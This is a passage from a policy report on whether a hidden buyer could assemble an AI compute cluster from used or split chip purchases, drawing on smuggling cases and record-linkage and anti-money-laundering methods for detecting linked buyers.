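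Most of that stock will not reach the resale market soon. It tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. Epoch AI attributes a little over 60 percent of the total to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, which design their own chips and have mostly used them in their own data centres. The most likely source of used hardware is therefore older Nvidia chips. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100s and closely related H200s sold by the end of 2024, and 0.9 million A100s sold in 2022 and 2023. Together these come to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents.

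The share of these chips that changes hands each year is a guess. Linda Li of Li-Tong Group, whose subsidiary handles retired computer equipment, told Resource Recycling (2026) that most of the largest data-centre operators replace their core servers every three to five years. She expects the first real wave of retired AI servers between 2026 and 2029. Accounting practice suggests slightly longer lives. Philpot reports that in early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its to five and a half. If owners replaced chips every five years and resold all of them, about 20 percent of the stock would come up for sale each year once enough of it was old. The next table uses this as its high guess. The lower guesses, 2 and 5 percent, allow for owners who keep chips longer, move them to less demanding work or destroy them.

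| Share of older Nvidia chips resold each year | Used supply, H100-equivalents | Taken by treaty-size cluster | Taken by Grok 4-size cluster | Taken by xAI-size cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78,000 | 0.4% | 190% | 850% |
| 5% | 194,000 | 0.2% | 75% | 340% |
| 20% | 776,000 | 0.04% | 19% | 85% |

The treaty-size cluster would take a negligible share of a year's supply under any of these guesses. A group could build the xAI-size cluster from used chips within a year only if it bought almost everything on sale. Whether it could build the Grok 4-size cluster is uncertain, because that could take anywhere from a fifth of the year's supply to nearly twice the entire supply.

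Spending on equipment disposal suggests that the lower guesses were closer to the truth in 2025. GII Research, which sells market reports, valued the American market for disposing of data-centre equipment at $3.9 billion that year. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by the disposal firm HOBI, reports prices of $15,000 to $20,000 for a retired H100-class chip. If disposal firms had earned all $3.9 billion by selling used H100s, they would have sold 195,000 to 260,000. But the market also covers data destruction, transport and other equipment, so the real number was probably far smaller. The number could be larger than this implies if some firms record only a commission on each sale, or if owners often sell directly.

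Rental prices also affect the supply of used chips, because an owner who can still rent out an old chip has less reason to sell it. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar noted that the rent for an H100 had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025. He argued that newer chips, which do far more work for the same electricity, would eventually make old ones uneconomical to run and push many of them onto the resale market at low prices. But Epoch AI reports that rental prices then rose about 30 percent in 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Philpot adds that when some contracts for H100s from 2022 ended, the cloud company CoreWeave immediately re-rented the chips at 95 percent of the original price. While rents stay high, Li's wave of retired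 servers may arrive late.

The supply of used chips should still grow eventually, because many more chips are now in use. If owners were to resell 5 percent a year of all the Nvidia chips delivered by the end of 2025, they would sell about 600,000 H100-equivalents a year. A Grok 4-size cluster would need about a quarter of that.

### Who sells used chips, and in what lots

Sellers in the business market usually sell whole servers. Philpot puts the price of a used server with eight H100s at $150,000 to $180,000. At that price, the treaty-size cluster would cost about $6 million and the Grok 4-size cluster around $3 billion. Large cloud companies supply most of the used hardware, either directly or through disposal firms that test, wipe and resell it. Bitcoin miners leaving the AI business and companies that have closed AI projects also sell it. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary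 market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that online marketplaces are also starting to match buyers with suppliers.

A few owners will decide how many used chips reach the market, although it has many dealers. Epoch AI attributes most of the world's AI computing power to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. Smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research bodies and other businesses hold much of the rest. When one of the largest owners replaces a data centre, thousands of similar servers could go on sale together, and the owner would know which disposal firms took them. The servers are more likely to become untraceable in later sales, when a dealer splits the lot.

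Bankruptcies could also release a large, uniform batch of chips, but they are hard to forecast, and the resale guesses above do not account for them separately. In the United States, a court normally has to approve the sale of a bankrupt company's main assets, so a bulk buyer would leave a public record.

Used chips vary more than new ones. "Used" usually means the buyer takes a chip as is, while "refurbished" means a dealer has tested it and may offer a warranty. A server may also need new memory or storage, and Philpot notes that both became much more expensive between late 2025 and early 2026. Failure rates like Meta's come from nearly new hardware, so they may understate how many spares a second-hand cluster would need.

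Mixing chip models also wastes computing capacity, because faster chips have to wait for slower ones unless engineers give the faster chips more work. If an H100 and an A100 received equal shares, the H100 would be idle about two-thirds of the time. The formula can account for this with a lower utilisation value, which raises the number of chips needed.

Old A100s are also poor value for a large cluster at dealers' prices. It takes about 3.2 of them to equal an H100. Philpot gives a price of $7,800 for a refurbished A100 with the smaller memory, so one H100-equivalent costs nearly $25,000, which is more than HOBI's price for a retired H100. Informal sales can be much cheaper. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) repeats an online commenter's claim that used A100s sell for $2,000 to $4,000. But a Grok 4-size cluster would need about 464,000 A100s, more than half of all those that Nvidia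 sold in 2022 and 2023.

Kshirsagar points out that buyers of used servers also need power, cooling, a network and staff, which limits the market largely to organisations that already have data centres. Many of these organisations are potential sellers themselves. A front with no data centre would therefore be an unusual buyer of 95 servers, though it could plausibly keep one or two in an office or rented space.

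### Whether prices would reveal a hidden buyer

A buyer who takes a large share of the used chips on sale should push up their price, by an amount that depends on how sellers and other buyers respond. The estimates here rest on two guesses: that each 1 percent rise in price would bring 1 percent more used chips onto the market, and that it would discourage 1 percent of other purchases. A Grok 4-size cluster that took 19 percent of a year's supply would then raise prices by about 10 percent, and one that took 75 percent would raise them by almost 40 percent. The treaty-size cluster would raise them by no more than 0.2 percent, which nobody could detect.

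A 10 percent price rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. HOBI's price range for a retired H100 is $15,000 to $20,000, and refurbished H100s cost noticeably more than untested ones. Prices have also moved much further for reasons unrelated to hidden clusters. According to Philpot, used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024 before falling sharply. A group that spread its purchases over three years would reduce the 10 percent effect to about 3 percent.

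Data on used chip prices are also weak. Laurent warns that published figures are asking prices from particular sellers, which vary with condition and do not show what the market as a whole pays. Rental prices are easier to follow. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82 an hour for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200. But a group buying chips would affect rents only indirectly, by leaving fewer chips for cloud companies.

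That difference could help a monitor a little. When demand for AI grows generally, rents and used prices should both rise. If used servers became more expensive while rents stayed flat, someone might be buying hardware to keep, but a dealer could also be building up stock, or a government could be buying chips for its own researchers. The two markets may also diverge for other reasons. Barkr, a company that values chips as security for loans, calls them "divergent" in the subtitle of *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). A gap between the two prices would justify asking large dealers who had been buying, but it would not identify the buyer or show that several customers were linked.

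## What known smuggling cases show about order size

Smugglers have moved many AI chips into China despite US export controls, and their orders are the best available evidence of how hidden buyers behave. The known cases look little like structuring, which means dividing orders to stay below a size limit. A few companies that bought on a huge scale account for most of the chips, and none of the Justice Department's announcements of its main cases alleges structuring.

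### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Epoch reached the figure by combining two calculations. The first tracked chips leaving lawful supply chains. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, lowered the sum to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each one sells and added an amount for chips that buyers import without a reseller, which gave about 700,000. Both calculations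 draw on a few of the same press reports.

The first calculation depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has been discovered. Epoch's central assumption is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, although a note to the same study puts the top of the range at 60 percent. The assumption draws on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate was 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it was 33 percent. All else equal, a rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent.

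Epoch counts a sale as detected even if investigators discover it after the chips are long gone, so the detection rate also doesn't measure the chance of stopping a purchase. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier sales, but someone who built one cluster and then stopped buying would give them fewer opportunities to do so.

An earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*). Epoch's estimate for the same year is 169,000. Epoch based much of its reseller calculation on the CNAS model, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates.

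In their CNAS model, Grunewald and Fist largely assumed many small buyers. They modeled two smuggling routes: shell companies that each bought a modest number of chips from resellers outside China, and real cloud companies that bought in bulk and sent on part of their stock. They gave a 95 percent chance that smugglers were using the shell-company route in 2024, but only a 20 percent chance that they were also using cloud companies on a large scale. For the shell-company route, they assumed 38 to 150 sellers in China, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total.

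### Two cases account for most of the known chips

The cases that Epoch has since collected are far more concentrated. Two of them make up 89 percent of the total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. About 141,000 are in servers from the US company Supermicro that prosecutors say a single front bought for customers in China. Another 111,000 or so appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

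The other ten cases are much smaller. The largest involves about 10,000 H100s, and three brokers whom journalists interviewed or investigated each handled between 2,000 and 4,800. The two smallest cases on Epoch's list are a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 older A100 chips and a college student with six.

The Supermicro case alone involved almost enough servers for the Grok 4-size cluster, which would need about 193 buyers if each could purchase only 758 H100s. Prosecutors allege that one company bought all the servers in about two years, but they were for several customers, so the case does not show that anyone assembled them into one cluster.

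The two largest figures are also uncertain. Epoch's 141,000 covers everything the front bought, worth $2.5 billion, while prosecutors have specified only $510 million worth of servers that reached China. The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia processors that the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia later counted at its sites. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Even if only the $510 million is counted for Supermicro, and nothing for Megaspeed, the Supermicro case would make up about half of the remaining total.

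### The small trade

Small sales are common inside China. Epoch cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips. Reporters contacted 25 of them, and many sellers had dozens of chips available each month. A month later, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell such chips. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

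Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Those averages would imply a total of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist consider the data unreliable because some listings were probably fake and the largest deals would not appear online.

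Even these modest sales are large compared with the smallest clusters a monitor would want to detect. The treaty-size cluster needs 293 H100s, which a buyer could get from one order of 300 or in about eight months from a seller moving three dozen chips a month.

However, a hundred sellers in China could be supplied by far fewer buyers abroad, because one front can import thousands of servers and pass them to many dealers, who then sell them in small lots. Epoch could not tell how much of the resellers' stock came from large operations. The *Financial Times* reported that Supermicro's products were popular on the black market in 2025 and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million of hardware during a few months that year. Some of the small sales that journalists saw may therefore have come from very large purchases.

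Reported orders have also grown. According to Grunewald and Fist, press reports in 2023 described tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s. By 2024, brokers were selling hundreds or thousands. The growth may only reflect journalists getting better at finding big dealers, but there is no sign that smugglers switched to smaller orders as enforcement increased.

### How many fronts the cases involved

Most of the smuggling cases prosecutors have described involved a single buyer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* calls the front company in the Supermicro case "Company-1" and says it was based in Southeast Asia. A Supermicro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker allegedly told Company-1 what to order and helped it pose as the final user. The $510 million of servers went to China in about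 three weeks in spring 2025.

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation centred on Houston, led to the first convictions for smuggling AI chips. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s in about seven months, and both admitted smuggling. The US Attorney called Hao Global a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company had been inactive for ten years and bought from a single supplier in North Carolina. Its first sale was worth $10.8 million, enough for about 350 H100s at $31,000 each,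 so the company did not need a long series of small orders to gain its supplier's trust.

Other front companies made repeated purchases of moderate size. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports or attempted exports through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never taken part in a property deal. The first two carried 400 A100s in total, equivalent to about 126 H100s. A California company, ALX Solutions, made at least 21 shipments, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Epoch attributes about 1,600 H100s to ALX. If those 21 shipments carried all of them, each carried about 76 chips on average.

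The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a newer case, against the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. The indictment cites one purchase order, priced at about $7.6 million, for 27 servers with H100s, or 216 chips at eight per server. About 40 orders of that size would add up to the $300 million that prosecutors allege. If Earthmade's other orders were similar, none would look extraordinary alone, but anyone who added up a year of the company's purchases would see a very large buyer.

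The known case closest to a network of many buyers is another part of Operation Gatekeeper. A criminal complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, alleges that his associates obtained chips through "straw purchasers" (fronts) and "intermediaries". The Justice Department does not say how many there were, but says they falsely described the chips as being for customers in the United States or in countries that did not require a licence. The alleged purpose was to hide the destination. The chips were later collected in a few US warehouses, where an undercover agent watched workers relabel them in May 2025. Agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News.

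Repeated shipments alone are not structuring, and prosecutors do not allege structuring in their announcements of these cases. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from one California supplier, but it does not include an allegation of structuring either.

### How the cases came to light, and what courts have established

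| Case | Alleged size | Buying companies | Known signs or official steps | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million sent to China | One | BIS put shipments to the buyer on hold | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | One | Commerce Department monitoring flagged suspicious activity in 2024 | Criminal investigation; no charges announced |
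| Gatekeeper: Hao Global | $160 million exported or attempted | One | Agents stopped 32 chips in February 2025 | Owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Gatekeeper: Gong and an alleged associate, Benlin Yuan | More than $30 million seized | Several; number not given | Undercover agent visited a warehouse in May 2025 | Both charged in late 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s sent; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | One | Officers stopped the last two exports | Four people charged in November 2025 |
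| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | One | Payers did not match the stated recipients | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million | One | Indictment cites bank records and emails | Owner charged in autumn 2026 |

Officials rarely explain in their announcements what first made them suspicious, so the table lists the earliest sign or step they describe. Megaspeed is the clearest exception. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported by Business Today, Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring systems detected possible diversion. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's site in June, when Nvidia also stopped selling to the company.

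In the ALX case, the company said it was exporting to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia, but payment records showed that those firms never paid it, while companies in Hong Kong and China did. That mismatch would be just as visible for a small order as for a large one. According to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, an Nvidia spokesman said the company's controls also cover small sales of older chips on the secondary market. If the Janford allegations are true, those controls did not prevent the export of 400 A100s.

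Large orders did not guarantee early detection either. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. A monitor who counts machines without checking that they work could miss such a substitution.

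Courts have established only a small part of this record. Hsu and Hao Global have admitted their offences. Ting-Wei Sun, the broker in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not prove the $2.5 billion total or the guilt of the other two defendants. Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027, while the Taiwan manager remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant.

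The outcome of the ALX case is less clear. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California federal court sentenced a defendant to a year and a day in June 2026, in a case from the same US Attorney's office. The defendant may have been one of the two people charged over ALX, but that is unconfirmed.

### Whether small schemes are rare or only unseen

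Smugglers may use a few large fronts because splitting purchases among many is difficult. Registering another company is cheap, but each new front also needs a willing supplier, a believable use for the chips and people who will keep quiet. A front the supplier already trusts can order again. Company-1 had help from inside the manufacturer, which a hundred separate buyers could not easily have obtained. A case outside China fits the same pattern. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that one Indian pharmaceutical company supplied Russia with nearly 9,000 AI chips in six months.

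Small schemes may be common but go unnoticed. A large front leaves more invoices, shipments and witnesses, and prosecutors have more reason to pursue it. The joint statement on Megaspeed counted 17 defendants in six investigations, far fewer than the resellers journalists found online.

In Epoch's table, the two largest cases contain about 8.4 times as many H100-equivalents as the other ten combined. If smaller schemes were less than roughly an eighth as likely to be detected, they could together have moved more chips than the large ones. That difference in detection is plausible for schemes involving a few thousand chips. It would have to be far greater for very small schemes to have moved as many, because the student, the Shenzhen merchant and the completed Janford exports total only about 147 H100-equivalents. However, three cases are too few to estimate how many similar ones exist.

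Epoch's grey-market reseller calculation gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than 400,000 of which do not appear in the known cases. Those chips could have come from several more Supermicro-sized fronts or from hundreds of small ones. A group that wanted a cluster for itself would be even harder to detect, because it would not need to advertise chips for sale.

The cases therefore show that large fronts can supply enormous quantities, but they give no reliable upper limit on small purchases.

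### Avoiding a ban and avoiding a threshold

These buyers were trying to get around the ban on sending chips to China, and that ban has no size threshold. They had to hide the chips' destination, and one front with false paperwork could do that for 10,000 chips as well as for ten. A buyer facing a reporting threshold would have a reason to split orders, which these smugglers lacked, so the absence of splitting in these cases is only indirect evidence of what such a buyer would do. Future cases may be no more informative, because the November 2026 licence rule for countries such as Malaysia has no size threshold either.

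One case comes closer to testing whether buyers split orders to avoid scrutiny. A broker called William arranged the $120 million order that led Nvidia to inspect a customer's site. The order was for about 2,400 H100s for a company in eastern China. Epoch AI quotes a press account saying the order was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection. The buyer apparently did not respond by splitting the order. The chips spent some weeks in a rented data centre in Malaysia before moving to China. The account comes from interviews with smugglers, and the buyer may not have known beforehand that the order's size would bring inspectors.

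Smugglers' orders can still help a monitor judge where a threshold would have an effect. Earthmade's order for 216 chips and the orders for 200 to 300 that a Chinese vendor described are all well above the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, but below 758 H100s and the old yearly allowance of 1,700. A per-order threshold of 758 would have missed all of them, even though nobody is known to have chosen those sizes to avoid a check.

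## How separate purchases can be linked to one buyer

A monitor can link small orders to one hidden buyer if the orders share something, such as an owner, an address, a source of money or a destination. The monitor can add up purchases by known owner, compare company records for less obvious similarities, trace payments and deliveries, or look for unusually many orders just below a threshold. Ordinary computers can handle these checks because chip sales are few compared with bank payments. The harder problems are that no single organisation holds all the necessary records and most of the companies a test flags are likely to be innocent.

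### Adding up purchases by known owner

The simplest method is to group sales by customer and total the chips. This requires an identifier that stays the same across sellers, such as a company registration number, and a record of who owns each customer.

Banks already keep totals of this kind, but *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) points out that bank software often adds up only the payments between two parties. If one person sends money to ten others, the software may keep ten separate totals and never combine them. Criminals can also easily avoid a fixed rule once they learn how it works.

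Searching ownership records can extend the totals to companies with different names. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for links between a customer and a restricted company, and rate the method's effectiveness as medium. A monitor could use the same search to group buyers who share an owner. The search depends on filings that name the real owner, but a front company's shares may be held by a nominee on someone else's behalf. Like the Affiliates Rule, the method would miss fronts with no recorded tie to the hidden buyer, though it should catch a company that splits an order among its own subsidiaries.

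### Comparing records that share no identifier

Record linkage can sometimes find ties that ownership records leave out. It is the process of deciding from imperfect data whether separate records concern the same person, company or group. The standard method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, compares two records field by field. *Probabilistic Record Linkage of Two Gun Violence Data Sets* (2025) gives the date, city and zip code of a shooting as examples of useful fields. For chip buyers, useful fields might be the delivery address, contact number and directors' names.

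An analyst estimates two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees if the two companies buy for the same principal. The second, *u*, is the probability that it agrees by chance if they are unrelated. The field then contributes a weight:

Weight if the field agrees = log<sub>2</sub>(*m* ÷ *u*)

Weight if it differs = log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

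Agreement on a field is stronger evidence that two records match when that field rarely agrees by chance. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the example of birth year, which is almost always the same in two records of one person but rarely the same in records of two different people.

The next table applies the formulas to two companies that have each bought servers. The probabilities are invented.

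| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery building | Same | 0.6 | 0.001 | 600 | +9.2 |
| Contact number | Different | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Director | Different | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Server model | Same | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | +2.0 |
| All fields | | | | about 840 | +9.7 |

This combination of results is about 840 times as likely if the companies are fronts for one buyer as if they are unrelated. That is not conclusive, because nearly all pairs of companies are unrelated. Suppose that 20,000 companies buy AI chips and that 100 of them are fronts for the same buyer. Only 4,950 of the about 200 million possible pairs consist of two fronts, so the odds against any given pair being two fronts are about 40,400 to 1. After the comparison, the chance that these two companies are both fronts is still only about 2 percent.

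If a bank found that the same third company had funded both purchases, and the funding field had an *m* of 0.4 and a *u* of 0.0001, the total weight would rise to 21.7 and the chance that both purchases had the same buyer would rise to about 99 percent. Sellers and company registers could supply the fields in the table, but only banks would know who had provided the money.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) explains that in the full Fellegi–Sunter method, the analyst sets two cut-offs. Pairs that score above the upper cut-off count as links, pairs that score below the lower one do not, and a person reviews the rest. Software can estimate *m* and *u* without any known matches by repeatedly guessing which pairs match and updating the probabilities. Researchers have used this approach to link voter files of more than 160 million records each, and a register of chip buyers would be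 small by comparison.

A monitor then has to combine pairs into groups, because the group's total is what matters. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) first discards every pair with a match probability below 5 percent and then clusters the rest. That cutoff would remove the pair in the table if it were applied before the bank's evidence arrived. Errors also spread at this stage, because one false link can merge two innocent groups and one missing link can split a hidden buyer's purchases into two totals that are each below the threshold.

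Fronts are harder to link than voters. The usual software compares spelling, so it treats a name in Chinese characters and the same name in Latin letters as different. More fundamentally, fronts are separate companies, and software that learns without examples would probably learn to recognise duplicate records of one company instead, such as a firm that appears under two spellings. The values of *m* for fronts would have to come from past cases, but most known smuggling cases involved a single buying company. *CVPL* (2026), a study of how easily someone could re-identify people in protected data, notes that the classical method usually assumes cooperation. A hidden buyer, however, has reason to make its fronts look different.

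### Following payments and deliveries

A buyer can give each front company a different address and director, but it still has to fund them all and collect the chips. Money laundering investigators look for a similar pattern, called scatter-gather, in which one account pays many intermediaries that all pay one destination. In a chip scheme, one funder would pay the front companies, and the chips would all go to one place. The payments appear in bank records and the deliveries in shipping records, so a monitor would have to match the two for each front company.

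Deprez and colleagues designed a score for how closely an account's surroundings resemble this pattern. When the intermediaries lead to a single destination, the calculation is:

Score = share of intermediaries that deal with the destination − share of possible pairs of intermediaries that deal with each other

The score is 1 if a funder pays ten companies that all ship servers to one warehouse and have no dealings with one another. It is 0.6 if only six of them ship there, and 0 if all ten ship there but also all trade among themselves, as members of an ordinary corporate group might. The score does not account for amounts or dates, and it assumes a single layer of intermediaries. An investor who backs ten unrelated start-ups that rent space in the same data centre would also score 1.

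Most published tests of such methods use simulated transactions, because banks rarely release real ones. On networks that Deprez and colleagues generated, an average of about half of the ten highest-scoring accounts were laundering money. When they added a decision tree trained on labelled examples, the share rose above nine in ten. The smallest networks inflate these averages, because roughly half or more of all accounts in them were part of a scheme. When the intermediaries were existing accounts with other business of their own, only about a quarter to a third of the trained models' top ten were correct. Front companies with real customers would probably be similarly hard to find.

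A larger simulation by IBM had two million accounts, of which about 0.2 percent counted as launderers. Deprez and colleagues examined the thousand accounts that each method ranked most suspicious. Launderers made up just under 4 percent of these accounts for the best version of their own method, and about 3 percent for a neural network that used only the pattern of connections. When the same network also used amounts, currencies and the number of banks involved, the figure was 48 percent. This suggests that a chip monitor would benefit from collecting order sizes, prices and payment details as well as the names of the parties.

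Some evidence comes from real payments between the Chinese payment platform Alipay and E-Commerce Bank, which Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025) searched for laundering schemes in *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*. For each of its accounts, each institution listed the payments between the two institutions that led away from or towards that account. If the payments leading away from an account at one institution largely matched those leading towards an account at the other, the two accounts might be the ends of one scheme. The institutions compared compressed codes of these lists, so neither had to hand over its full transaction records.

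Tian and colleagues picked 100 of the detected groups at random. In 59, the companies had identified more than half of the accounts as illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and two were not laundering. Most alarms therefore had some basis, although one illicit account does not make a whole group guilty. The sample does not measure how many schemes the method missed. Performance can also fall sharply when crime is rare. A simpler method that had all the data in one place had an F1 score of about 0.9 on two simulated datasets, but 0.05 on the dataset with the rarest laundering. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of offenders caught.

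Models detect illicit activity much better when they can learn from known cases. *Project Hertha*, a joint study by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions. Using payment-system data, a model trained on known cases identified 39 percent of the illicit accounts. Models that looked only for unusual behaviour found 6 percent, and 92 to 95 percent of the accounts they flagged were innocent. A chip monitor would begin with few known cases. Project Hertha also left out business accounts, which most chip fronts would use.

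### Looking for orders just below a threshold

A monitor can also look for structuring without naming suspects, by checking whether a new threshold changes the sizes of orders. Suppose sellers normally handle 400 orders a year in the size range just below the threshold. If customers order independently, that number will usually vary by about 20, the square root of 400. A count of 500 after the rule takes effect would be 100 above normal, or five times the usual variation, which would almost never happen by chance.

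The test would not show which orders were suspicious. About 400 of the 500 would be ordinary, so an order picked at random from the range would have a one-in-five chance of being one of the extra 100. Even those 100 might be unrelated to a hidden cluster, since honest customers also trim orders to avoid paperwork.

Small schemes would not stand out from normal variation. The 19 buyers needed for a treaty-size cluster would add about one standard deviation to the count of 400, and chance alone would produce a rise that large about one year in six. A Grok 4-size cluster bought under the 758-chip cap would be much easier to notice. If sellers normally received 30 orders a year just below that cap, another 193 would be obvious.

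AI servers usually contain eight chips, so order sizes already bunch at multiples of eight, which complicates the test. A monitor needs a baseline from before the rule, or from a similar market without it. It should compare the share of orders in each size range rather than the number, because orders of most sizes become more common in a growing market. The test also needs data from most sellers, since a dealer that received five of the 100 extra orders would see nothing unusual. It cannot detect splitting into orders well below the threshold.

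### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. In the earlier example, 100 of the 20,000 buyers are fronts. A test that catches 80 percent of fronts and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent companies would give 80 true alarms and 995 false ones, so about 93 percent of the alarms would be wrong. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that many bank alert systems have similar false-alarm rates, as high as 95 percent.

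Combining tests helps a great deal if they are independent, meaning that an innocent company that fails one is no more likely to fail another, and the same is true of a front. The next table is based on three such tests, each assumed to be as accurate as the first.

| A company is flagged if it fails | Fronts flagged | Innocent companies flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given test | 80 | 995 | 7% |
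| At least two of the three | 90 | 144 | 38% |
| All three | 51 | 2 or 3 | 95% |

Requiring all three signals nearly eliminates false alarms but misses 49 of the 100 front companies. Missing them may be acceptable if investigators can trace payments from the 51 they find to the others. If missing a front company is worse than questioning innocent companies, the two-of-three rule is better.

Real signals are not independent. Subsidiaries of one company, or start-ups with the same investor, may share an office, a funding source and a data centre for innocent reasons. Suppose that 30 percent of the innocent companies that fail the first test also fail the second, and that half of those fail the third. There would then be about 149 false alarms instead of two or three. Careless fronts would also tend to fail several tests. If the second and third tests each caught 95 percent of the fronts that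 had failed every earlier test, 72 fronts would fail all three. About a third of the alarms would be correct, rather than 95 percent.

The match weights in record linkage have the same flaw, because adding them up treats each field as independent evidence. Two companies may share an address, a phone number and a company secretary only because they use the same business centre. *CVPL* reports a test with correlated fields in which the standard method linked 93 percent of the records, but only 13 percent of its links were correct. The test used privacy-protected data rather than purchase records, so the figures do not carry over directly, but someone monitoring chip sales could make the same kind of error.

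Signals from different sources are more likely to be independent. A shared address and phone number may both come from the same order forms, while an employee's tip does not. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of evidence, including security features in chips, sensors, whistleblowers and national intelligence. They want each layer to be able to expose violations by itself. They also aim to check that nobody has a large, dispersed collection of chips. However, they consider the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a treaty-size cluster of 293 H100s would be too small for their scheme.

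A monitor can also reduce false alarms by looking only at the highest scores. When the payment-system model in Project Hertha flagged the 500 riskiest accounts, 5 percent of them were innocent. When the researchers set it to catch 51 percent of the illicit accounts, 73 percent of the accounts it flagged were innocent.

False alarms may be easier to manage for chips than for cash. If each of the 1,075 alarms from a single test took two working days to check, about ten investigators, a small team for a national programme, could clear them in a year, provided they could obtain the records.

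### Who holds which record

Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes from Nvidia to the final customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server makers such as Supermicro and Dell. The rest buy through numerous resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The next table shows what each business or agency would normally know.

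| Record holder | What its records show | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | Serial numbers and direct customers | Customers of server makers and resellers |
| Server maker | The chips in each server and its own customers | Other makers' sales and later resales |
| Distributor | Quantities supplied to each reseller | The resellers' customers |
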